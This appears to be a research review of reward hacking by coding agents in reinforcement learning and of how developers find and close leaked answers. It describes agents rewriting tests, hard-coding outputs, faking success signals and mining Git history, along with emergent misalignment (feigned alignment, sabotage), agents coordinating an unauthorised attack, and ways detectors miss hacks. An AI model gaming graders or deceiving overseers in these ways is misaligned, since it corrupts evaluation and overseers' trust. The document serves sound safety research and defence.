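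Two further experiments make it likely that the bad examples caused the change. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems. They also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate had been below 20% in the main experiment, but it reached about 80% when 5% or more of the examples were hacks.

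The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. A smaller model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead. As hacking spread, honest performance got worse, and some models gave up on problems they could previously solve.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the researchers showed the models a few of the tests and looked for solutions that hard-coded the expected results. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An AI judge decided which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial. Hard-coding results differs from rewriting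 a test, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a single method of cheating.

All of these hacks tampered with the evaluator. In this game, tampering leaves a wrong answer behind, so the researchers could clean their data by checking each answer. The same check would not remove examples with recovered code, because that code is usually correct.

### Experiments in which hacking barely grew

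The non-profit research group EleutherAI had trouble getting models to hack at all. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. Each problem description contains a hint from which a model could, in principle, work out the grader's flaw. The group mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one example run, measured hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that a weak test had missed.

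The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were similarly skilled at hacking, each finding about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for hacks. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

These results agree with *Countdown-Code* more than they seem to, because Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack there either until the researchers had fine-tuned it on contaminated examples. It is less clear why Qwen3-Coder-Next, from a related family, learned its GitHub tricks without any reported prompting. The kind of exploit could be part of the reason. In EleutherAI's problems, the model has to work out a particular grader's flaw from a hint, and a trick that works on one problem may be useless on the next. Cloning the original repository works in much the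 same way on every task built from a public project, so each success reinforces commands that will be useful again. Qwen3-Coder-Next is also a larger model trained for longer attempts, and no experiment has shown which of these differences matter.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found even less growth, but it studied a different fault, test suites that accept wrong programs. The "leak" is reward given for bad code, and the model is not shown any answers. The study was preregistered (its main hypotheses and tests were fixed in advance). Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests of a Python benchmark called MBPP, about three per task, and another group on the same tasks with about 105 stricter tests per task. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, with five repetitions per group.

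On problems kept out of training, the models trained with strict tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained with weak tests. The study's upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well under the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as a meaningful difference. The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones, and found that 48% were really wrong. In the other cases the fault usually lay elsewhere, for example in the strict tests. But the share of rewards going to such programs hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

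Untrained versions of the models already made most of the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach the models to exploit the tests. The lack of growth is notable because in about 12% of the groups where at least one attempt passed, every passing program was wrong. In those groups, training rewarded only wrong programs, much as it rewards only the lone copied answer in the duration example.

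This doesn't show that leaked answers are harmless. A model that benefits from a weak test wrote a program as it always does, made a mistake and happened to pass. A model that recovers a deleted function has taken extra steps, such as searching the disk, and training can reinforce those steps on every later task. Zhang also makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Still, it would be valuable for studies of leaks to adopt Zhang's method of checking what the model did before training as well as after.

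### Is searching a learned shortcut?

Gui argues that searching for leaked answers is a "learned shortcut" that models acquire in leaky training environments, not a sign of intelligence. Gui did not train any models or compare any before and after reinforcement learning, so the claim is an inference from how finished models behave.

The inference has some support. Every model in the study had the same tools and instructions, so Gui attributes the differences between them to their training. Different models also used similar sequences of commands, some of them specialised. One such command lists every object in Git's storage, which is an odd thing to try unless it has worked before.

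But besides reinforcement learning on leaky tasks, training includes the public text and code a model first learned from and examples written by other models. *Countdown-Code* shows that a student model can inherit a tendency to cheat from its teacher. Models that learned from the same teacher, or from the same discussions of Git on the web, might search in similar ways even if their developers had closed every leak.

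Another possible explanation is that the agent has learned to be generally resourceful. Reinforcement learning rewards agents for persisting, trying another approach and looking around when they are stuck. An agent with those habits might search for an old copy of the code even if no such search had ever been rewarded. The Qwen team's remark that new methods appeared as capability increased fits this explanation as well as it fits Gui's.

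*SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training software engineering agents, gives some support to both. Its model tried on its own to retrieve fixes with commands such as `git log` and `git show`. The developers intercepted these attempts throughout fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the attempts should have earned no reward in that run, though the model may have brought the habit from earlier training. When the developers later removed the restriction, the model's score fell slightly. The drop was small enough that it could be chance, but they suggest that the model had never learned to use the leaks well, so trying to use them worked less often than ordinary problem-solving. If they are right, an agent can be inclined to search for leaks without having been rewarded for it, but needs practice to benefit from them.

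The prompt can also cause a model to search. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* added an instruction telling four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it, and to search the history of every symbol named in the task. A senior programmer might give a new colleague the same advice, but the suggested search covered all branches, and the repositories still contained later commits. With the instruction, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 21.12% more problems on SWE-Bench Pro and had the largest estimated leakage of the four models (27.60%). Its score fell to 43.39% when the researchers corrected for the leaks. The model still used later history when asked to, although its developers had tried to keep such history out of its training. Gui's models all had the same prompt, so it can't explain why they differed from one another, but it could still explain why so many of them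 searched.

Forbidding cheating in the prompt doesn't reliably stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on contest problems with an exploitable grader. The system prompt described the exploits, and its versions ranged from asking the model to use them to prohibiting them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking, but all four models still learned to hack.

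Agents may also be imitating engineers, who often read old commits to see how a bug was fixed before. In the returning-bug case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, the agent's edits followed the earlier fix almost line by line, and its final message mentioned "the fix pattern used before". An agent that regarded this as cheating might not have mentioned it. Imitation is a good explanation for that case and for routine searches of the log, but a poor one for searches for hidden tests or for commits that no reference points to, because engineers rarely look for either when fixing a bug.

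Gui's explanation is therefore more convincing for the specialised searches than for the ordinary ones, but even for the specialised searches, the evidence that leaky training caused them is indirect. Gui also treats learned shortcuts and intelligence as alternatives, but an agent may need considerable skill to discover a shortcut before training can reinforce it.

### Tricks or a general drive

Training on hackable tasks could teach an agent a set of tricks or a general tendency to pursue reward. The difference matters where those tricks don't apply, because an agent that pursues reward would look for new ones, while an agent that has learned only the tricks should behave well.

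In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, in varied coding environments chosen or built to be hackable. They never told the models that the hacks existed. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. Some tests ran shell commands and checked whether they succeeded, and GPT-OSS learned to replace the shell program with a dummy that always reported success.

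In one environment, the model was supposed to write its own version of a library's function, but it learned to import the library and wrap the original instead. This is similar to using a leaked answer, and of these training experiments, it comes closest to the behaviour Cursor reported.

In new environments, the trained models tried to hack much more often than the untrained ones, but they didn't try very hard. In a maze task, a model could have found the file that calculated its reward by searching the disk. The models rarely looked, though they gamed the reward successfully when they did. More often, they tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a mild preference for using them.

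OpenAI's o3 shows some evidence of a more general drive. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers gave o3 beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grader would reward, then tested it where the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew as training progressed. o3 went through far more reinforcement learning than academic groups can afford, so a general drive may appear only at a larger scale.

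If the toolkit account is right, agents will learn searches that work the same way in every environment, such as listing all branches or cloning the original repository. It gives less reason to expect them to exploit unusual files like a type-checking cache, which an agent has to notice and decode. Cursor's model did find and decode one, which suggests either that it had a broader habit of looking around or that it was a capable model doing ordinary exploration.

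### Does the habit spread to other conduct?

A model rewarded for cheating on coding tasks could also become less trustworthy in other settings, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The name comes from earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to give malicious advice and say that humans should be enslaved.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the best-known study of whether reward hacking has this effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers told a pretrained model about three hacks, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then trained it on Anthropic's coding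 environments, where the hacks worked. One hack makes the program exit with a success signal before the tests have checked anything. Another returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever it is compared with. The third adds a configuration file that makes the testing tool report failures as passes.

After the model learned to hack, the researchers gave it six tests for other misconduct and, according to Yudelson and Ivanov, found strong and consistent misalignment in all of them. The model pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Training on documents about hacking did not have this effect by itself, so the change came after the model was rewarded for hacking. Rogero adds that ordinary training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

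Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AISI repeated the experiment with open models and public tools. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is public, and GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most settings. When documents described the hacks instead, only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

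The other misconduct was weaker and less regular than in Anthropic's study. In the prompted runs that the researchers list as their worst, models misbehaved in 4.0 to 6.4% of cases on average. The highest average in the document runs was 12.8%, for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo. Most of that came from a single test called Frame Colleague, on which the model misbehaved in 65% of cases. If the average weighs all six tests equally, as the published figures imply, the average for the other five was

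$$\frac{6 \times 12.8 - 65}{5} \approx 2.4\%$$

A 7-billion-parameter comparison model, trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled, also became slightly more misaligned, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with hacking. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo differed more clearly from its comparison model.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misconduct beyond hacking. Their trained models scored around zero on Anthropic's six tests, with one exception. Kimi sometimes failed a test about disrupting monitoring, but it had also failed that test before training. They also tried to produce misalignment by telling GPT-OSS, partway through training, that hacking was unacceptable and a clear sign of a misaligned model. Its hacking dropped briefly and then returned, and it still behaved normally on the other tests.

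| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B |
| Source of knowledge about the hacks | Prompt or synthetic documents | Prompt, synthetic documents, or both | The models' own discovery |
| Training tasks | The company's real coding environments | Contest problems with three hacks | Varied, mostly coding environments with many hacks |
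| Other misconduct | Strong on all six tests | Inconsistent, mostly on one or two tests | Almost none |

### Why the results differ

Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the choice of models is the main reason their results differ from AISI's, because both of their models become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. But the results for GPT-OSS 120B, the only model used in both replications, suggest that the choice matters. Its misconduct rose little in AISI's prompted runs and fell in a further set of runs that combined documents and prompts. The two replications' results differ little on this model, and most of AISI's positive results come from Olmo.

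The models' starting points may be the deciding factor. GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 were finished products, and their developers had presumably already trained them to behave well. Anthropic started with a pretrained model, and AISI's Olmo models had received only part of their usual training. A model with a less settled character may change more when rewarded for cheating. This would matter to developers of coding agents, who may run reinforcement learning on coding tasks before or alongside other training.

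The synthetic documents may also contribute by teaching a model to think of many different exploits as one thing, "reward hacking", and to associate it with bad character. In AISI's experiments, the documents increased misconduct in two of the four models before the models received any rewards for hacking. But documents can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and AISI also found misconduct in runs that used only prompts.

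Another possibility is that misconduct spreads when the model thinks of its behaviour as cheating. Golechha and colleagues trained a model with a KL penalty, which discourages it from drifting far from its original behaviour. The model hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt, and it showed less misconduct elsewhere than a model that reasoned openly about the hack. Yet GPT-OSS openly wrote about cheating in Yudelson and Ivanov's runs and did not become misaligned, so thinking of the behaviour as cheating is evidently not enough to cause misalignment.

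The published record may also overstate the effect. A reader's comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacking failed and went unpublished. If the comment is right, Anthropic's result could be real but unusual.

None of these studies isolated the effect of leaked answers. Most of their hacks deceive a grader, which is hard to mistake for honest work, whereas reading an old commit or a cache often looks like ordinary engineering. If misbehavior spreads because the model sees its conduct as wrong, learning to recover a deleted function may spread it less than learning to fake a test result. An agent that copies a fix after the prompt has banned copying would be closer to the cases in these studies.

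### From one agent to another

Hacking can also spread between agents without further training. Hu and colleagues gave models code written by other models that had learned to hack, as reference examples for new problems. Given five examples from a hacking version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 73.6% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.0%, and GPT-5.5 in only 0.2%. The hack was a configuration file for the testing tool, which looks like normal test infrastructure, so some models may have copied it without understanding what it did. A hack that ended the program early spread less.

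METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. They were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept their cheating, but we can't tell from the incident whether earlier rewards for cheating had taught them to act this way.

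### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Anthropic found three ways to reduce the spread of misconduct: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed, and leave that statement out when they deploy it. The model may still hack during training, but it is then following instructions, so developers hope it won't learn to see itself as an agent that ignores what people want.

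Rogero calls this one of the more successful countermeasures but notes that researchers don't understand well why it works. Later work found that, despite it, misconduct can remain hidden and reappear in particular contexts. Anthropic's researchers recommend using it alongside other defences.

Tests by other groups gave mixed results. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues told the model to exploit the loophole during training, and hacking nearly disappeared once they removed the instruction. But the model solved fewer problems honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the bad examples beforehand worked better. In AISI's experiments, a prompt asking the model to hack led to more misconduct on average than any other prompt tested, the opposite of what one would expect from Anthropic's results. When a reader pointed this out, Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed that the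 rates were too low and uncertain to support a conclusion.

For leaked answers, an inoculation prompt might permit the agent to use any existing copy of the code it finds. This could prevent the agent from learning that breaking rules is rewarded. It would not make the reward a better measure of programming, because the agent would still earn full marks for copying and would get no practice at writing the feature. The permission could even make this worse, since an agent allowed to copy has less reason to try writing the feature first.

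## How are leaks found and closed before training?

Training can't reward an agent for copying an answer it can't reach, so developers try to remove every reachable copy before training starts. In a feature-deletion task, this takes much more than deleting the feature. The table lists a reasonable sequence of steps for a builder who makes a task by removing `parse_duration` from the date library.

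| Step | Leak it closes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function and its tests | The source code, and examples of its behaviour | Other features that call the function |
| Delete caches, compiled files, build logs and installed copies | Residual artifacts | Rebuilding without a network, if downloaded dependencies go too |
| Rebuild the library from the reduced source | Old versions inside compiled or packaged files | The build itself, if it needed the deleted code |
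| Cut or replace the Git history | Commits and branches that contain the function | Version numbers derived from tags, and looking up why code was written |
| Restrict the network | Published copies of the library | Installing packages and reading documentation |
| Add the hidden tests only after the agent finishes | The inputs and expected results | Grading, if the agent's changes stop the tests from running |
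| Apply the agent's patch to a clean copy and test it there | None, but it undoes changes to tests and tools | Solutions that rely on something outside the patch |

### Rebuilding without the answer

The usual check that a task is solvable puts the removed function back, which can leave new traces of it after the cleaning. It is safer to run the check in a disposable container, as Ye and colleagues did for CodeMidas, and to build the agent's container only from the reduced source.

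For tasks with a reference patch, Xiaomi repeats the check eight times, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. The repetition catches tests whose results vary by chance. The check can also show that the cleaning went too far, but only if the builder runs it after the cleaning and under the agent's network restrictions.

It is often hard to tell which files contain the answer and which ones the project needs. Xiaomi deletes the binaries and bytecode that the project generated and cleans caches outside the repository, but keeps the third-party dependencies needed to rebuild the project offline. This distinction fails when a dependency contains a copy of the project. For example, Python's standard installer, pip, includes its own copy of the requests library. If a builder removed a feature from requests, pip's copy would still contain it in most Python containers, and deleting that copy would break pip.

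For every task, Xiaomi keeps the commit history up to the base commit and removes later commits and the references to them. If a task was made by deleting a feature, the earlier history still contains that feature, so this rule protects the task only if the builder first starts a new history from the stripped code.

Starting a new Git history removes the project's tags, which some builds need. Many Python projects use setuptools-scm to work out the version number from the latest Git tag and the number of commits since. Without tags, the date library might get a version such as 0.1, and a package that requires version 2 or later may fail to install. If the Git folder is missing, the build can stop with an error. The builder can avoid both problems by setting the version number by hand.

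Unlike the agent, the builder has a copy of the deleted code and can use it to search for leftovers. Git names each stored file by a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents, so the builder can calculate the original file's hash and check whether Git's store still has an object with that name. This finds an exact copy even if no branch or tag leads to it, but not an older version of the file that also contained the deleted code. A text search for distinctive lines can cover the rest of the disk, though the builder has to unpack archives first and search compiled files for names instead of lines.

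### Network rules

Xiaomi isolates its containers from the network so that agents can't download upstream fixes or other releases of the project. It also tells agents not to retrieve existing solutions. Zarov and colleagues turn the network off where they can, but some of their tasks require downloads. For those, they route traffic through a proxy that runs outside the container and allows or blocks each request.

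The proxy applies one set of rules while the environment installs what it needs, then switches to a stricter set before the agent's first command. It closes every connection opened under the old rules, so a download left running from setup can't get around the new ones. Because the proxy inspects the contents of encrypted connections, its rules can allow some pages on a site and block others. In machine-learning tasks, for instance, agents can download packages and pretrained models but not datasets from Hugging Face's hub.

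Such rules are easy to get wrong, because a builder may not know what an honest solution needs to download. The proxy therefore has an audit mode, which records the requests a rule would refuse but lets them through. When the proxy refuses a request, it immediately gives the reason, so the agent's tools fail quickly instead of hanging. Cursor's strict harness is simpler and uses a fixed list of permitted package registries.

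### Poolside's three rounds

Adams and colleagues, by contrast, closed their leaks after agents had used them. When Poolside's model jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend in 2026, the team read its attempts and traced the jump to the Git history. One task concerned Ansible, a tool for automating system administration. The agent searched the log of every branch for `ensure_type`, the function it had to change, found a recent commit, and displayed the whole change to see the expected implementation.

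The team removed all history outside the current branch. Someone had reported the same flaw to SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers the year before, but the benchmark images Poolside used still had it. Adams and colleagues sent fixes to SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench, and Harbor, a harness that runs both benchmarks.

Agents then turned to GitHub. In a Django task, one tried to clone the project and search its log, but the command failed. Blocking GitHub worked well for the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, but agents went on to look in package registries and web archives. One agent working on Astropy tried to download an older release to read a function as it was before recent changes. That attempt also failed, but it shows that blocking only newer releases would leave a gap, because an older release may contain working code if the bug is a regression.

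Some tasks need the web. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to download a video of the text adventure *Zork I* from YouTube and extract the player's moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched for the moves on speedrun.com, a site where players post their fastest runs. A builder could put the video in the container beforehand and cut off network access. Adams and colleagues object to doing this in general, because they want agents to be able to search the web. They conclude that benchmark design alone can't stop these hacks while agents have network access.

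That conclusion is persuasive for a benchmark meant to imitate normal use. Developers of training tasks have more freedom. They can block network access for tasks taken from public projects, and train agents to use the web on other tasks with unpublished answers.

### When the agent controls the machine

Testing in a clean copy works only if the agent produces a patch. Zhang and colleagues use this method for their feature-building tasks. In their bug-repair tasks, they restore protected test files before running the verifier. Some of their terminal tasks are harder to isolate. In one, the agent must build a service that detects anomalies in sensor data and leave its server running, so the grader has to test a machine that the agent could change.

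Zarov and colleagues have a similar problem. Their agents have administrator rights in the container, so an agent could replace the compiler, the system libraries or the programs that a checking script relies on. The team keeps reference answers on a separate server, which also compares the compiler tools and graded inputs with a list it made during setup. The list includes each file's change time. An agent can reset a file's modification time, the date that most programs display, but it can't fake the change time because it lacks permission to set the system clock.

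The team rejected some stricter designs. Grading on the separate server would make tampering in the container irrelevant, but it would run the agent's code next to the reference answers. Another design would run each submission in a jail, a restricted area within the container, and stop with an error whenever the jail failed. But an agent could then deliberately break the jail to avoid a bad grade.

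A jail had already failed without anyone noticing. The agent was asked to write a version of Redis, a database server, in Rust. It submitted a small Rust program that started a server written in Python. The jail should have prevented this, but it couldn't start under the administrator account, and the grader silently ran the program without it. A copy of Python also remained in the container, outside the usual folders.

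The same set of tasks contained answers that the builder couldn't safely delete. An agent that had to write a Markdown parser in Go found a Markdown library in the folder where Go was installed and copied it into its project under a new name. Removing such code could damage Go's tools. Zarov and colleagues therefore check how a submission is built. Their Rust rules forbid code that bypasses the compiler's safety checks, functions that start other programs, and dependencies outside an approved set. They also search the container for Python by checking the contents of each file, so they can detect renamed copies.

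Each rule tends to close one version of a shortcut. In the C compiler task, an agent stored the results of known test programs in a table that matched programs regardless of names and spacing. When the team also altered the programs' structure, for example by adding redundant parentheses, the table missed 98.6% of the altered programs. The team still considers generating new programs for every build the only complete fix.

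Hardening can also penalize legitimate work. In 23 environments, Zarov and colleagues repaired faults such as safeguards that blocked legitimate builds and output limits that hid results. If the environment gives a correct program a score of zero, the training update makes the behaviour that produced the program less likely. The team now measures how a new safeguard affects real attempts, and lets the environment re-evaluate a block.

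Developers can limit the damage by separating failures caused by broken environments from wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues exclude attempts that ended in an infrastructure failure from both the group's average and the update. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records failed environment builds, timeouts and invalid patches as separate outcomes. It also leaves 113 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks out of one evaluation set because of public reports of faulty environments, broken container images or unreliable grading. Discarding a task takes less work than repairing it, but if developers mainly discard projects that are hard to clean, the agent gets less practice on that kind of software.

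### Xiaomi's hack agent

Xiaomi looks for remaining problems in two ways. First, a coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent examines the patches, test results and full logs. The auditor works out what a correct solution requires and judges each patch before comparing its verdict with the reward. The tests may be too weak if the auditor rejects a patch that passed, or too strict if it accepts one that failed. Xiaomi also checks the logs for shortcuts the coding agent took to earn its rewards. But this method can find only the leaks that an ordinary agent happens to use in four attempts.

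The second method is a hack agent that searches for leaks. Xiaomi gives it examples of leaks from early experiments, such as solutions recovered from caches or from preinstalled copies of the project. The agent checks these routes and looks for new ones. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the agent found many routes that Xiaomi had neither seen during training nor covered in its cleaning.

Xiaomi closed those routes and ran the hack agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. It repeated this until the hack agent found no successful exploit in any environment. The report gives the share of hackable environments in each round only in a chart. It doesn't specify which model served as the hack agent or how many attempts it made per environment, so it's unclear how thorough the final search was.

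Xiaomi also tried to change the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. It collected cases in which the model hacked the reward, then had the model identify the error in its reasoning, correct it and continue the task properly. It included these examples in an earlier stage of training. The report says they improved the model's alignment but gives no measurements. The low rate of confirmed hacking in Xiaomi's final run (under 2% of attempts) doesn't by itself show that the environments were clean, because a model trained to avoid shortcuts may not use a leaked answer even when one is available.

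### The released MiMo tasks

Xiaomi released about 3,000 software engineering tasks along with its models. Zarov and colleagues found finished implementations on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks (19%). The two sets of tasks may be the same, since they are close in size, but Zarov and colleagues do not name the release they used. *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't state whether the released tasks went through the hack agent's rounds.

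If they did, the result is hard to explain. Listing a repository's branches is one of the first things agents try, and an agent told to find exploits should have noticed a complete answer on the main branch. Xiaomi may have prepared the released tasks separately, or the branch may have come back during packaging. Zarov and colleagues could also have used a different version. The 19% is therefore good evidence that those tasks leaked, but weak evidence about the environments Xiaomi used to train its own models.

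Anyone who trains on a public set of tasks should repeat the checks on the exact containers they will use. The developer checked only particular copies, and rebuilding or repackaging a task can bring back a leak that those copies no longer had. In this case, listing each repository's Git branches and searching them for the missing code would probably have been enough to find the leak.

### What a failed search for exploits shows

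A successful exploit proves that an environment has a hole. A failed search shows only that one agent, with certain tools and a limited number of attempts, didn't find one. Suppose a leak is obscure enough that the hack agent finds it in 5% of attempts. The chance that ten independent attempts all miss it is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If 100 environments had such a leak, the search would declare about 60 of them clean. Xiaomi's training makes 16 attempts at a task each time the task comes up. If the trained model found the leak as often as the hack agent did, the chance that at least one of those attempts would succeed is

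$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

One success among 16 attempts would then have a large positive advantage, so training would reinforce the leak that the search had missed.

The hack agent looks for leaks on purpose, so it should usually find them more often than the model being trained, which makes a failed search more reassuring. But its attempts aren't independent. A model that doesn't try opening a type-checking cache the first time may not try it the tenth time either. The model being trained also improves during the run and makes far more attempts. Each step of Xiaomi's training used about 25,000 attempts across all its tasks.

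Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training but discovered many kinds of fault only by reading what agents did during training, and they eventually merged 305 fixes. Xiaomi's hack agent, however, found routes that nobody had seen in training. Searching before training and reading what agents do during it seem to find partly different problems, so a developer has reason to use both.

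The definition of an exploit also affects which leaks are found. If the hack agent counts as successful only when it passes the tests without doing the work, a partial leak won't count. The search might then miss the function signature that Cursor's model recovered from a cache, because an agent with the signature still has to write the function. To find partial leaks, a developer has to ask the hack agent to report any trace of the removed code, whether or not it leads to a pass.

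A clean result also goes out of date. If the network is open, someone may publish a new release or a copy of the solution after the search. A more capable model may be able to use a file that the hack agent opened and dismissed as unreadable.

Developers could measure how well a hack agent finds leaks by planting some on purpose. They might hide a compiled copy of the deleted function in 50 environments, leave an unreachable commit in another 50, and count how many the agent finds. If it found 45 of the compiled copies but only 10 of the commits, developers could be fairly reassured when it found no other compiled copies, but it could easily have missed other commits. The test wouldn't measure how well the agent finds kinds of leak that nobody thought to plant.

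## How is the use of a leak detected and penalised during training?

No search finds every leak, so developers also need to detect when an agent uses one. Adding hidden tests would expose a duration function that returns 5,400 for "1h30m" and wrong values for other inputs, but a recovered copy of the original `parse_duration` would pass every test.

Comparing the agent's code with the original helps a little more. If the agent's function has the same comment about old config files, the agent almost certainly copied it. But many bugs have one obvious repair, and two programmers working independently will write the same line. An agent can also rename variables, and a function reconstructed from bytecode has no comments to match. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the record of how the agent got its code.

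### Three detectors in EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025, revised May 2026) compares three ways of catching reward hacking on a benchmark of 154 hard contest problems. For each one, the agent works in a folder that contains the problem, a solution template, some test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit any of these files. The researchers hold back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. They flag a submission if it passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one, if the agent edited or deleted a test file, or if a language model judge classifies the code as a hack.

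Failing a held-out test did not reliably indicate a reward hack. Across three commercial agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI), 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics that handled many inputs without solving the general problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The held-out tests also missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code, which passed every test because the benchmark's test cases were poorly spread.

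Only Gemini edited or deleted test files, and its solution was correct each time. It usually deleted the testing script after passing, apparently to tidy up. The file-edit check therefore caught no wrong solutions in this experiment.

The judges did best. GPT-5 read only the problem statement and the final solution file. Among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were hacks, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged three other submissions. All but one of these errors came from a group of nine problems with faulty tests, where what counts as a hack is debatable. It could have missed more, because the researchers mostly reviewed submissions that at least one method had flagged.

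These results don't apply to leaked answers. The hacks in EvilGenie were hard-coded results and edited tests. A hard-coded result is visible in the finished code, so a judge can find it without knowing how the agent worked. If the agent submitted a recovered copy of `parse_duration`, the same judge would have no reason to flag it, because the code is a good solution.

Judges also make more mistakes on larger tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, whose judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on longer tasks, where detection had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, compared with 1% in EvilGenie. Detection missed about one hack in six in both METR's evaluation and EvilGenie.

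### How a trajectory auditor works

An auditor for leaked answers has to examine the trajectory. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on rewards for coding agents, describes an auditor that ran during training. Its monitor logged the agent's commands, network requests and Git operations, the files it opened and edited, and its final patch. In the duration task, such a log might contain a text search for `parse_duration`, a match in `build/lib`, a command that prints the matching file, and an edit that adds the function to the main source folder.

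The monitor then looks for steps where the agent could have obtained an answer, using a list of patterns from the Qwen team. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it may indicate, and the response. The patterns include searching for the original pull request, opening the upstream version of a change, and looking up commit hashes.

An auditor still has to interpret each match. The text search in the example is legitimate, because a programmer would run it to see which other functions call the missing one. Printing the copy in `build/lib` reveals the answer, but an auditor can recognise this only if its input includes the task, which was to write that function.

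The auditor may also have to decide whether the submitted code depends on what the agent found, but developers differ on whether this matters. The Qwen team counts every trajectory that triggers its monitor as a hack, whether or not the patch passes. Xiaomi's grader, described in *MiMo-V2.6*, removes a reward only when the evidence confirms that the solution depended on an external or leaked answer. If an agent opened the old copy after finishing its own version, Qwen's system could therefore count the trajectory as a hack, while Xiaomi's could let the agent keep its reward.

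Xiaomi's grader is an agent that examines all the attempts at a task together, along with the repository, patches and test outputs, and can run further tests. Comparing attempts may make copying easier to spot, since a copied solution might share odd details with the original that the other attempts lack. The grader also receives the pass or fail result of each attempt, which it needs to rank the passing solutions by quality. Cursor withheld these results from its own auditor.

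Auditing at this scale is expensive. Each of Xiaomi's training steps has about 25,000 attempts, each 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. Grading of all kinds took 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model, or about $330,000. A developer could save money by auditing only the attempts that passed, since the others get no reward. But it would then miss failed searches for leaks, which show where agents are looking and which leaks they may soon find.

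Agents also invent shortcuts that no pattern covers. After each stretch of training, the Qwen team has a reviewing agent read a sample of recent trajectories, favouring those that passed or triggered the monitor. It adds to the list any new shortcut that keeps recurring, but a rare one could go unnoticed for a long time.

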